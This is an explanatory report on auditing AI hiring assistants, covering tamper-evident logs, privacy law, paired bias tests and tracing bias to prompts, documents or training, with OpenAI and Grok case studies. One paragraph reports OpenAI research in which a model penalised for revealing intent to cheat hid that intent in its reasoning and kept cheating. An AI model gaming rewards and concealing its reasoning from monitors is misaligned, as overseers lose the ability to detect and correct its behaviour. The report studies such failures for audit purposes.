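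In controlled tests, the method could detect a single step of further training, and it would cost about 14 cents a year per model, compared with $146 or more for two methods that compare written answers. But no vendor confirmed any particular change, so the 37 are still only suspected. The method also works only where the vendor reveals token probabilities. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, only 23% of the hosted models that Chauvin and colleagues could reach revealed them. GPT-6 Astra does not, so the invented employer could instead rerun a fixed set of fictitious applications every week and compare the recommendations. This is cruder, but it tests the behaviour the employer cares about.

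The vendor will eventually withdraw the model, which makes replay through that vendor impossible. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic gave two months' notice that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its own service. An employer with open complaints should run its replays during the notice period and store the results. Another host may keep the model longer. Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's service listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic had retired it. But a model with the same name can behave differently on another host, because the filters and numerical precision may differ.

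### What a citation in the output is worth

If the invented assistant wrote "lacks recent ward experience (hiring guide, p. 7)", the citation would not prove that the criterion came from the hiring guide. In a typical retrieval system, software splits documents into passages, gives each an identifier, and adds the passages that best match the request to the prompt, along with their identifiers. The model then generates an identifier in its answer the same way it generates the rest of the text, and the interface turns it into a link. Unless the deployer adds a check, nothing ensures that the cited passage supports the sentence beside it.

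Studies of such citations have found many errors. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), human raters examined answers from four search products. The citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they accompanied. Wu and colleagues (*Nature Communications*, 2025) found that, even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's statements in answer to medical questions had no support in the sources it cited. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025) found serious sourcing problems in 31% of more than 3,000 answers about the news.

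Developers have since replaced most of the models in those tests, so current rates may be much lower. The tests also involved the open web, where finding the right page is harder than choosing between a job description and a hiring guide. An employer should therefore measure its own system by having someone compare a random sample of a few hundred cited sentences with the stored passages.

The stored passages make this check possible. FINOS's *Providing Citations and Source Traceability for AI-Generated Information*, guidance from an open-source foundation for the finance industry, recommends keeping a link between each retrieved passage and the part of the output based on it. Ideally, citations should also point to the version of the document that existed when the output was generated. The guidance adds that an accurate citation can lead to a source that is wrong or biased.

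### Making later tampering visible

Anyone who can edit a log can alter it after a complaint arrives. Ojewale and colleagues therefore want audit trails to be append-only, so that staff can add entries but not change them, and tamper-evident, so that a chain of hashes reveals any change.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short number of fixed length. Changing one letter of the data gives a completely different hash, and with a modern function such as SHA-256 nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same one. In a chain, the software calculates each hash from the new record and the hash before it:

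hₙ = H(rₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here rₙ is record number n, H is the hash function and hₙ₋₁ is the hash of the previous record. Suppose someone at the invented employer deletes the blocked draft from record 20417. The record no longer matches its hash. If they replace that hash, record 20418 stops matching, because its own hash was computed from the old one. Replacing each later hash in turn moves the mismatch to the next record, up to the newest.

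An insider with full access could recalculate every later hash, which would take seconds for a log of this size. The employer can detect this by sending the latest hash each day to an auditor or a timestamping service outside its control. A rewritten chain would then not match the deposited hash. Records made since the last deposit could still be altered without detection, so a busy system needs more frequent deposits.

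An intact chain proves that nobody has altered the records since the deposit, but the records may have been wrong from the start, for example because the vendor returned the wrong model name. The chain also can't reveal an output that the software never logged, although the employer can look for gaps by comparing the number of records with the number of applications in its recruitment system.

### Storage costs and privacy

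Storage is almost free for the invented employer. If it receives 100,000 applications a year and keeps 40 kilobytes of text for each (18 for the application, 8 for the retrieved passages, 6 for the system prompt, 3 for the outputs and 5 for everything else), it would store 4 gigabytes a year, or 16 over the four years that California requires. Keeping the original PDF files, at half a megabyte each, would add 200 gigabytes over the same period. At 2.3 US cents per gigabyte per month, a common price for cloud storage, all 216 gigabytes would cost about $5 a month.

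Storage needs more planning for large services and AI agents. Ten million requests a day at the same size would fill 146 terabytes in a year and cost about $3,400 a month to store. An agent working through a long task may send its whole history back to the model at every step. With a history of a million tokens, or roughly 4 megabytes of text, fifty steps could produce 200 megabytes of mostly repeated material. Storing each block of text once and referring to it by its hash removes most of the repetition.

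Privacy is a harder constraint. OpenTelemetry's format leaves out prompts and outputs unless the deployer chooses to include them, and an earlier OpenTelemetry text listed sensitive user data as one of the reasons. This default is sensible for software that only monitors speed and errors. But an employer that kept it would log timings and token counts without recording what the model wrote about anyone.

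The GDPR's principle of data minimization limits an organization to the personal data it needs for its purpose. Replacing names with codes is a common precaution, but here it would damage the evidence, because a replay without the applicant's name cannot show whether the name affected the output. The employer could keep the full record encrypted and use a coded copy for routine statistics. Recruiters need the final summary, but hardly anyone needs the blocked draft about medical treatment. Access to full records should require a stated reason and be logged. The software should also remove passwords and access keys before it stores tool calls, because anyone who stole the log could use them.

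An applicant may ask the employer to delete the record. Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to erasure. Its exceptions include data an organization needs to meet a duty under EU or national law or for legal claims. The employer may therefore be able to keep the record of a disputed rejection but have to delete others.

Deleting personal text does not have to break the hash chain. The employer can store the text separately and put in the chain only a hash of the text combined with a random number, called a salt. To erase the record, the employer deletes both the text and the salt. The chain can still be verified, but without the salt, nobody can test guesses about the deleted text against the remaining hash.

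The vendor may also hold a copy. Unless Anthropic expressly authorizes an exemption, it requires 30-day data retention for Claude Fable 5.2, so an employer using this model could not truthfully promise that every copy would be deleted immediately.

Courts can override a deletion schedule. In May 2025, in the copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had chosen to delete. The duty to keep new logs ended that September. The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats, with identifying details removed, from users who had no part in the dispute, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026. A deployer should assume that someone may demand any log it still holds, and should set its deletion schedule before a dispute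 begins, because deleting relevant records afterwards can be unlawful.

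## Testing outputs for bias

The hypothetical employer has a record of what its screening assistant recommended for every applicant, so it can count how often women and men got through and see whether outcomes differ between the groups. It can also rerun the same applications under different names to see whether the assistant treats otherwise identical applicants differently.

### Outcome rates from the logs

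Suppose the assistant recommended an interview for 30 of 100 women and 42 of 100 men. The selection-rate ratio is one group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by the highest group's rate, so here it is 0.30 ÷ 0.42, or 0.71. US federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below four-fifths (0.80) as evidence of adverse impact. The employer must then show that its selection method is related to the job, as Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) explain in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*.

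The ratio takes no account of how many people applied, and in small groups it can move a long way by chance. A standard check divides the gap between the two rates by the typical size of a chance difference:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the combined rate, which is 72 of 200, or 0.36. This gives a z of about 1.8. By convention, a difference is significant at the 5% level when z exceeds 1.96, so this one falls just short of significance. If the assistant treated both groups alike, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 8% of the time.

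The table repeats the calculation for larger groups. All the figures are invented.

| Applicants per group | Women recommended | Men recommended | Ratio | Gap in percentage points (95% interval) | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 42 | 0.71 | 12 (−1 to 25) | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 420 | 0.71 | 12 (8 to 16) | 5.6 |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 4,200 | 0.95 | 2 (1 to 3) | 2.9 |

With 1,000 applicants per group, the ratio is the same but chance is no longer a plausible explanation. The smallest sample does not show that the assistant is unbiased, since it is compatible with a true gap of 25 points. The last row shows that a large employer can have a gap that is almost certainly real and still satisfy the four-fifths guideline, even though a 2-point gap at that scale means 200 fewer women recommended.

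Even a gap that is certainly real may have a cause other than bias. Suppose the employer was filling two posts, and the assistant recommended 25% of applicants for an intensive-care post and 50% for a ward post, regardless of gender. If 80 of the 100 women but only 32 of the 100 men applied for the intensive-care post, the assistant would have recommended 30 women and 42 men in total. The employer should therefore compare rates within each post before drawing a conclusion. It should also calculate the rates separately for the assistant's recommendations and the recruiters' final decisions, because the recruiters may widen or narrow the gap.

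The four-fifths guideline may soon be removed from federal rules. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded on 9 June that the guidelines containing it "embrace an unconstitutional reading of Title VII", the main federal law against employment discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces that law, has sent the White House a proposal to rescind them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reports that the government's agenda scheduled the final rule for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027.

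Employers would still have reasons to calculate the ratio. Under disparate impact theory, a neutral policy can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that this liability will outlast the guidelines. New York City's bias-audit law also requires employers to publish similar ratios, though it sets no pass mark.

### Changing only the name

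A paired test runs the same case twice, changing only a group signal, such as a name. This holds qualifications fixed, which isn't possible when comparing different applicants in the log. Suppose the invented employer runs each of its 200 logged applications under a woman's name and a man's name. The assistant recommends an interview for 80 applications under the man's name (40%) and 64 under the woman's (32%), a gap of 8 percentage points.

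The evidence lies in the pairs where the two answers differ. In this example, 52 applications pass under both names and 108 under neither. Another 28 pass only under the man's name and 12 only under the woman's. If the name had no effect, those last 40 pairs should split about evenly. McNemar's test compares the two counts:

z = (28 − 12) / √(28 + 12) ≈ 2.5

Chance would produce a split this uneven less than 2% of the time. The same two rates from 400 different applicants, 200 in each group, would give a z of only 1.7, because differences between applicants would add noise. Pairing removes that noise, so 200 applications that were inconclusive as a log are enough here. (Confirming that a later correction worked may take many more.)

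The test does not establish that names explain 8 of the 12 points in the log, because both figures are uncertain. The rest of the gap could come from qualifications, the mix of posts or signals that remain when the name is changed, such as membership of a women's sports club. The test also does not show which part of the system reacts to the name, so component tests are needed to find it.

Several details of the design affect the result:

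- **Names.** A name can suggest age or social class as well as gender, so a tester needs many of them. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, matched twelve male and twelve female Japanese first names by how common they were and gave every candidate the surname Sato.
- **Repeated runs.** The tester needs to know how often identical requests get different answers before reading anything into a difference between names.
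- **Order.** Some systems compare two applicants side by side. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found that all four models they tested picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second. For two of the models, the weaker résumé usually won if it came second. A tester therefore has to run each comparison in both orders.
- **Scores.** A yes-or-no answer can hide a change in the model's assessment. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, one model's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but it still shortlisted the candidate every time.

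### An audit of 2,484 résumés

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) applied the paired method to several kinds of output. They turned each of 2,484 anonymous résumés into twelve versions, one for a woman and one for a man from each of six racial or ethnic groups. They kept the qualifications and past jobs the same but changed the name, title, pronouns, affiliations and some descriptive words. Five models processed every version in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert with fairness training. In separate requests, each model estimated a salary, listed ten suitable jobs and wrote a short recommendation.

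The male versions received higher average salary estimates in all ten combinations of model and role. The gap ranged from 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year. The fairness-trained role did not reliably narrow it. Telling the model to judge by the name alone, while still showing it the whole résumé, widened the gap in eight of the ten combinations.

Part of the gap came from the descriptive words. The women's versions used words such as "empathetic" and the men's used words such as "decisive", imitating how people often describe each gender. To separate the effect of these words from that of gender, Keita and colleagues took 300 of the résumés and combined each set of words with each gender's name, title and pronouns. The words used for men raised the estimate for all four models in this experiment, in both roles. With the words held constant, the male name, title and pronouns raised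 it for three of the four models in the recruiter role, by 1.2% to 1.5%, and for only one in the expert role. This smaller effect is better evidence of bias, because "he/him" obviously doesn't justify a higher salary, whereas an employer might argue that "decisive" does.

The top five jobs for the male and female versions of a résumé had few titles in common. But when Keita and colleagues sent one model identical requests twice, for only eight résumés, the two lists differed about as much as the male and female lists did. The only consistent difference between the male and female lists was that the first job was managerial slightly more often for men, by 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points.

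The written recommendations used more words for warmth to describe women and more words for assertiveness to describe men. Most of this difference came from repeating adjectives in the résumés, and it shrank sharply when the researchers excluded adjectives that appeared in only one version of the résumé. An audit of only the job lists or recommendations would have missed the clearest effect. The invented employer should therefore test its assistant's summaries as well as its recommendations, and should not expect the results to match.

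The choice of models limits how far the study's findings apply to current systems. The models include GPT-3.5, which has since been withdrawn, GPT-4o-mini, and two small models that anyone can download.

### Which groups do models favour?

Some newer models favor female names instead of male ones. Hoffstedde and colleagues tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format. Female names scored higher on average with every model, and the difference was statistically significant for four of them. The overall gap was small, at 0.16 points on a ten-point scale. Telling the models to ignore gender made no meaningful difference.

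Roy and colleagues tested four downloadable models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with Indian surnames. They found no significant difference in scores or shortlisting between surnames associated with the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which India's constitution protects, and other surnames. Individual results could still differ sharply. One model gave the same weakened résumé 55 points under the name "Pooja Nadar" and 78 under "Pooja Duraisamy", and other cases went the opposite way. Nghiem and colleagues found a similar symmetric instability in summaries.

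*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that the direction and size of a gap between demographic groups can depend on context. According to Keita and colleagues' summary, simple anti-bias instructions failed once the prompt included realistic hiring details, and interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates.

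The wording of the job advertisement also affects candidates' scores. Kitahara and Yamaguchi gave six small models profiles that stated the candidate's gender or race. Advertisements with words such as "competitive" lowered the scores of female candidates, and phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered those of non-White candidates. Stated labels are a much cruder signal than names, so these results are weak evidence of how large the effect is on real applications.

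| Audit | What the testers changed | Output | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Black or White name | Phone screen | White names with the oldest model; neither group, or Black names by up to 3 points, with models from 2024 on |
| Keita and colleagues | Name, title, pronouns, affiliations and descriptive words | Salary estimate | Men, by 1% to 3% |
| Hoffstedde and colleagues | Japanese first name | Score | Women, with four of five models |
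| Roy and colleagues | Indian name | Score and shortlisting | No group on average |
| Karvonen and Marks | Signals of race and gender, in a realistic context | Interview decision | Black and female candidates |
| Kitahara and Yamaguchi | Stated gender or race, and wording of the advertisement | Strength of recommendation | Men and White candidates, with some wordings |

The studies measured different things, so their findings conflict less than they seem to. A model could recommend more women for interviews and still suggest lower salaries for them. Testing gender and race separately is also not enough. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment with about 361,000 résumés in which a GPT model gave higher scores to women but lower scores to Black men.

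One proposed explanation for the preference for women, mentioned by Hoffstedde and colleagues, is that post-training overcorrects for older patterns in the training text that favoured men. The audits above do not test this explanation or cover the leading models of December 2026. The invented employer therefore cannot look up which groups its assistant is likely to favour, and has to test its own model with its own prompt and job descriptions.

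### Clues that remain without a name

In the Japanese experiment, removing names before the model read the applications nearly eliminated the gap between women and men. But those applications differed only in the name, so the result shows only that removal works when there is no other clue to gender. Removing names also led GPT-4o to refuse 42% of the requests in which a filter had replaced the name.

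A résumé can suggest ethnicity and gender even without a name. For *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 résumés without names for jobs in Singapore and made 40 variants of each. The variants differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies, chosen to suggest one of four ethnic groups and one of two genders. The models they tested could identify both almost perfectly. Languages revealed ethnicity, while gender became clearer as other details accumulated, such as a robotics club or a hobby of baking pastries. Human readers did about as well as the models.

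The details also affected how 18 models ranked the résumés. Those that suggested Chinese or Caucasian candidates generally ranked above those that suggested Malay or Indian ones, and Chinese men most often came first. The gap between the best and worst of the eight groups averaged 6 to 7 percentage points.

Some of these details could be relevant to the job. A robotics club may suggest technical interest, and an employer in Singapore might value Mandarin even if the advertisement does not mention it. But Tan and colleagues found a similar ranking in occupations dominated by men, by women and by neither, so job relevance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The effect of language is harder to classify. The clues were also deliberately stereotypical, so the study measures how models respond to strong signals and does not estimate discrimination against real applicants.

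The invented employer should run paired tests on hobbies, languages and memberships as well as names. It needs to decide beforehand which of these details its criteria allow the assistant to consider.

### Can a model's explanation reveal bias?

Asking the assistant for its reasons and searching them for signs of prejudice would take much less work. Such a search could find something, as with the blocked draft that mentioned medical treatment in the employer's invented log. An explanation that mentions gender or ethnicity would also be a good reason to rerun the application without that detail.

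The absence of such remarks is weak evidence that a model is unbiased. Karvonen and Marks reported that the bias in their hiring experiments did not show in the models' written reasoning. In a smaller experiment by Keita and colleagues, a male name, title and pronouns raised the salary estimates of three models in the recruiter role but had no detectable effect on the warmth or assertiveness of their written recommendations. Reading only the recommendations would not have revealed the effect on pay. Roy and colleagues also found that models' stated reasons often did not match their decisions.

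Asking a model for an explanation might change its decision. Tan and colleagues ran their tests with and without a request for a short rationale before the verdict. With the request, the average gap between the best and worst groups rose from 6.5 to 7.2 percentage points in head-to-head comparisons, and from 6.3 to 7.2 when models scored résumés individually. But some models improved while others got worse, and tests for a consistent direction were not significant. This is weak evidence that explanations amplify bias, but it is a good reason not to rely on them to reduce it.

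Training can also make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to its behaviour. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI showed this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They trained a model on coding tasks and penalized it when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to hide the intention and went on cheating. The finding is not about demographic bias, but it suggests that training a model not to write about race or gender could make biased decisions harder to spot without making them rarer.

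### Data on protected traits

A paired test needs no information about real applicants' gender or ethnicity, because the tester chooses the names, but comparing outcome rates between groups does. The employer can ask applicants to state their group voluntarily and store the answers where neither the assistant nor the recruiters can see them. Some people will decline, and if they differ from those who answer, the rates will be misleading. Guessing applicants' groups from their names avoids these gaps but misclassifies some people.

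In the EU, the legal difficulty depends on the trait. The GDPR generally prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not gender or age. The invented employer can compare women and men under the GDPR's ordinary rules, but it needs an exception to compare ethnic groups.

Article 4a of the AI Act, which the European Parliament and Council added in July 2026, lets providers of high-risk systems process special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The earlier rule, Article 10(5), covered only those providers. The new article extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. For the newly covered providers and deployers, the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights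 or lead to unlawful discrimination. The extension permits bias testing but does not require it.

An organization that relies on Article 4a must meet six conditions, in addition to the GDPR's other requirements:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough to find and correct the bias.
- Technical measures limit re-use of the data and protect it, for example by replacing names with codes.
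- Only authorized people have access, under confidentiality duties, and the organization documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The organization deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed this data and why other data would not do.

The first condition is a reason to start with paired tests on invented applicants. The employer can then argue that these tests do not show how real applicants fared. The ban on access by other parties is more awkward, since its plain wording seems to prevent the employer from giving ethnicity data to an outside auditor. It would be safer for the employer to calculate the rates internally and give the auditor only the totals. The employer can also keep the totals as evidence after deleting the data about individuals.

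Data protection authorities had objected to the Commission's first draft of the article. In their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, supported the wider permission in principle. But they wanted to restore the existing law's stricter standard, since the draft required only that the processing be "necessary", or "necessary and proportionate" for the wider group. They also asked lawmakers to allow the use of sensitive data for systems that are not high-risk only in sufficiently serious cases, to give examples, and to clarify whether the article created a duty to test.

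The final text meets most of these objections. It requires strict necessity throughout, states that the wider permission creates no duty, and gives as an example tools that assess applications for public permits or licences. It sets no separate threshold for how serious a bias must be, so an organization testing a system outside the high-risk category still has to decide whether a bias is serious enough and defend that decision to its data protection authority.

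## Finding the part of the system that causes the bias

The invented employer's paired test showed a gap of 8 percentage points between applications under men's names and the same applications under women's names. Any part of the assistant could be causing the gap, and testing its components can narrow the search.

### Setting up a component test

Everything except the part under test has to stay the same, including the applications, the two names on each, the model version and the stored text of the retrieved documents. The test copy of the assistant should also be unable to send emails, or it may reject real applicants. Before changing anything, the employer should run the full system twice to see how much the gap varies by chance. In *BiAxisBias* (2026), a study of how prompt wording affects measured bias, three identical requests gave inconsistent answers in 20 of 320 cases.

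| Part | Change to make | What the deployer needs |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Replace it with a bare instruction, then restore its lines one at a time | Its own prompt |
| Retrieved documents | Withhold all of them, then each in turn; vary their number and order | Stored copies |
| Fine-tuned version (a model trained further for the deployer) | Send the same cases to the original model | Access to the original |
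| Model version | Swap in an older version or another developer's model | A vendor that still offers it |
| Output filter | Compare the outputs before and after filtering | Logs of raw outputs |
| Human review | Show recruiters fictitious applications with the recommendation, without it and with it reversed | Recruiters' time |

Choosing a replacement for the removed component takes as much thought as removing it. With no system prompt at all, the assistant would have no instruction to recommend anything, so a test "without the prompt" has to use a bare instruction to choose between interview and rejection. A replacement document can also introduce bias. When Kitahara and Yamaguchi used job advertisements that stressed equal opportunity, White candidates scored 7.16 out of ten on average, while the other three groups averaged between 8.26 and 8.45.

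Even moving text from one part of the input to another can change how biased a model's output is. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) gave six commercial models the same demographic information in either the system prompt or the user's message. All six wrote more biased descriptions of groups when the information was in the system prompt.

The test should include human review because reviewers may pass on the AI's bias. *BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who saw recommendations from a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. Without the AI, they chose evenly across groups.

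### The invented employer's four runs

Suppose the employer suspects the system prompt and the retrieved documents of causing the bias. It takes 2,000 applications from its log and runs each under both names in all four combinations of the two parts, producing 16,000 recommendations. All the figures are invented.

| System prompt | Retrieved documents | Gap in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
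| Yes | Yes | 8 (6 to 10) |
| No | Yes | 7 (5 to 9) |
| Yes | No | 2 (0 to 4) |
| No | No | 1.5 (−0.5 to 3.5) |

The documents are the main cause of the gap. Withholding them lowers the gap by 6 points when the prompt is present and by 5.5 when it is absent. Removing the prompt lowers the gap by only 1 point with the documents and 0.5 without them.

The prompt may still be a minor cause. The intervals hold if the two names get different answers in about a fifth of pairs, as in the first test. In that case, the employer would need about 15,000 applications to distinguish a 1-point effect from chance. With only the original 200, even the 6-point effect of the documents would have an interval of roughly −3 to 15 points.

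The last 1.5 points have no explanation yet. They could come from chance (the interval includes zero), from the effect of names on the model itself, or from instructions the employer has never seen. Neumann and colleagues point out that deployers add their prompts to a developer's prompt they cannot see, so a run "without the prompt" does not test the bare model.

Once the employer has traced the bias to the documents, it should withhold the job description and the hiring guide separately, then remove passages from whichever one contributes to the bias. Kitahara and Yamaguchi tested the parts of their advertisements separately in this way. Replacing competitive wording with cooperative wording raised women's average score by 0.82 points on a ten-point scale. Changing the body alone raised it by 0.69 points, while changing the title alone had no detectable effect.

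Reading the documents for suspicious phrases is an unreliable way to find the cause of the bias. Karvonen and Marks found that a description of Meta's company culture led hiring models to favour Black and female candidates. They suspected its language about diversity, but the gaps stayed about the same when they removed every such phrase. *No Free Lunch* (2024) found that adding retrieved documents made models less fair even when the documents were free of biased content.

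The number and order of documents can also affect bias. *Does RAG Introduce Unfairness in LLMs?* (2024) tested the parts of a retrieval system with two Llama 3 models, which are now old. The software that selected the documents affected fairness more than any other part. Several versions of the system favoured women when they retrieved one document, but were nearly balanced when they retrieved five.

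Suppose the search ends at a sentence in the hiring guide that asks for "uninterrupted commitment". The sentence does not mention gender, and the two applications in each pair have the same career breaks. The model must therefore be applying the sentence more strictly to applications with a woman's name. Deleting the sentence would remove most of the gap, but switching to a model that applied it equally to men and women might do so too. The component test identifies a change that works on this system, but the employer should be wary of telling a regulator that the guide alone caused the bias.

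### Parts that act together

Changing one part at a time works in this example because the prompt and the documents act almost independently. Suppose instead that the guide contained the harmful criterion and the model followed the guide only because the prompt told it to. Removing either the prompt or the documents would eliminate the 8-point gap, so each would appear to cause all 8 points, for an impossible total of 16. If the prompt and the guide both contained the criterion, removing either one would leave the gap unchanged, so both would appear harmless.

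Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, deals with this problem in AI agents that work through many steps. One of the methods is the Shapley value, which averages a part's effect over every order in which the parts could be added. With two parts, this means averaging the effect with and without the other part:

credit for the documents = ½ × [(8 − 2) + (7 − 1.5)] = 5.75

The prompt gets 0.75 by the same calculation, and the two credits plus the unexplained 1.5 add up to 8. If the gap needed both parts, each would get 4. Shah checked the method on a simulated process that failed only when two particular steps both went wrong. The method gave those steps 0.44 and 0.45 and a third, irrelevant step about zero, very close to the known answer. The simulated process was simple, so this result is little evidence about how the method works on messier systems. Equal credit doesn't mean that fixing one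 part would leave half the gap. The four measured gaps are more useful than the credits for choosing a repair.

Real systems do show strong interactions. *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems* (Parihar and Cheng, 2026) scored a small Llama 3 model for stereotypes with and without retrieved documents and step-by-step reasoning. The score was 2.72 with neither, 2.33 with documents only, 2.77 with reasoning only and 3.41 with both. Documents reduced the bias when the model answered directly and increased it when the model reasoned first. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little, but the reversal is large enough to take seriously.

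Karvonen and Marks found something similar in hiring. With Meta's company details in the prompt and plain yes-or-no answers, three commercial models favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 percentage points. Asking for reasoning before the answer removed the gap, and adding an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. (For that last condition they had to replace Claude 4 Sonnet with an older version, because it rejected nearly everyone.)

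Testing every combination soon takes many runs, since six parts that can each be on or off make 64 combinations. The employer can start with 14 runs instead: the full system, the barest system, the full system minus each part, and the barest system plus each part. If removing a part changes the bias but adding it alone does not, it probably needs another part to cause bias. If adding it alone changes the bias but removing it does not, another part probably has the same effect. The employer can then test every combination of only the suspected parts.

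Agents are harder to trace because rerunning an early step also reruns every step after it. A harmless first step can look important only because the later step that made the harmful decision was rerun too. Shah's rule is to attribute the outcome to the latest step where rerunning still changes it. Asking a language model to read the log and identify the responsible step is easier but unreliable. Shah reports that on one 2025 benchmark, the best such method picked the right step only about 14% of the time.

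### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI gave an unusually full account of how it traced its models' goblin metaphors to their training. The metaphors were an odd habit rather than a social bias, but a developer could trace a bias by the same steps.

In November 2025, users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" had risen 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" 52%, but nobody found the increases alarming. Use of the words rose again after the release of GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that the "Nerdy" personality setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

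A general internet trend would have spread the word more evenly, so the setting was the suspected cause. Its system prompt included an instruction for "playful use of language", which was part of the explanation. But the figures did not separate the effect of the prompt from the effects of the training behind it or of the users, since people who choose a nerdy persona may also talk more about fantasy games.

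With help from its coding agent Codex, OpenAI then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward for the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs that mentioned the creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Both sets of outputs answered the same tasks, so users' interests could not explain the difference. OpenAI doesn't explain why a reward for nerdiness favoured goblins.

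The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the model also mentioned creatures without it. OpenAI found that these mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. Its explanation is a feedback loop in which the reward made creature words more common in the model's attempts, some of those attempts became examples for later training, and those examples made the words more common still. GPT-5.5's training examples contained goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. This is good evidence that the habit spread beyond the Nerdy prompt, but OpenAI did not report the direct test, which would be to train a model again without the reward.

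The trace depended on records that most organizations would not have. OpenAI could sort ChatGPT's answers by model and personality setting, and it had stored training outputs with their rewards. It could also measure the habit at different points in training and search the later examples. With only the ChatGPT logs, OpenAI would have traced the habit only as far as the Nerdy setting.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without its instruction against mentioning goblins, so any user could run this component test.

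The same timing would be more serious with a social bias, because a developer could remove the cause from its current product while already training the next model on biased examples.

### When the instructions are the cause

In 2025, xAI attributed several failures of its chatbot Grok to changed instructions, which are outside the model's weights. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users on X asked it unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes the company's statement that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that, according to xAI, whoever made the change had circumvented the review process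 for prompt changes. The company reversed the change and published its system prompts. In such a case, a dated history of the prompt is the most useful record because it shows which change to undo first.

In July, Grok posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler" after an update added outdated instructions to the system. The update was live for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI as saying it ran "multiple ablations and experiments" to find the cause, meaning that it removed pieces of the instructions to see which ones changed Grok's behavior. xAI blamed three passages. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and the others told it to reflect the tone of a post and reply like a human.

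Before xAI gave this explanation, outsiders had suggested that the model's training was partly responsible. In NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, pointed to the unfiltered online text that developers use to train such models. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) also concluded that training probably played a role. Both explanations can be true, because the instructions may have set off behaviour that the model's training made possible, just as the hiring guide and the model jointly produce the invented employer's gap. Running the same passages on another company's model would have helped to separate the two causes, but xAI's statement mentions no such test and describes the effects of the three passages without giving any measurements.

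Grok 4 had a different problem the same month. According to xAI's explanation, reproduced by the software developer Willison (2025), the model had no surname, so when users asked for it, the model searched the web and found the MechaHitler meme. When users asked for its opinion, it looked up what xAI or its founder, Elon Musk, had said. The words came from the retrieved pages, but the model initiated the searches. xAI changed the prompt and also promised "a fix to the underlying model", according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), so it evidently did not think the prompt was the whole cause.

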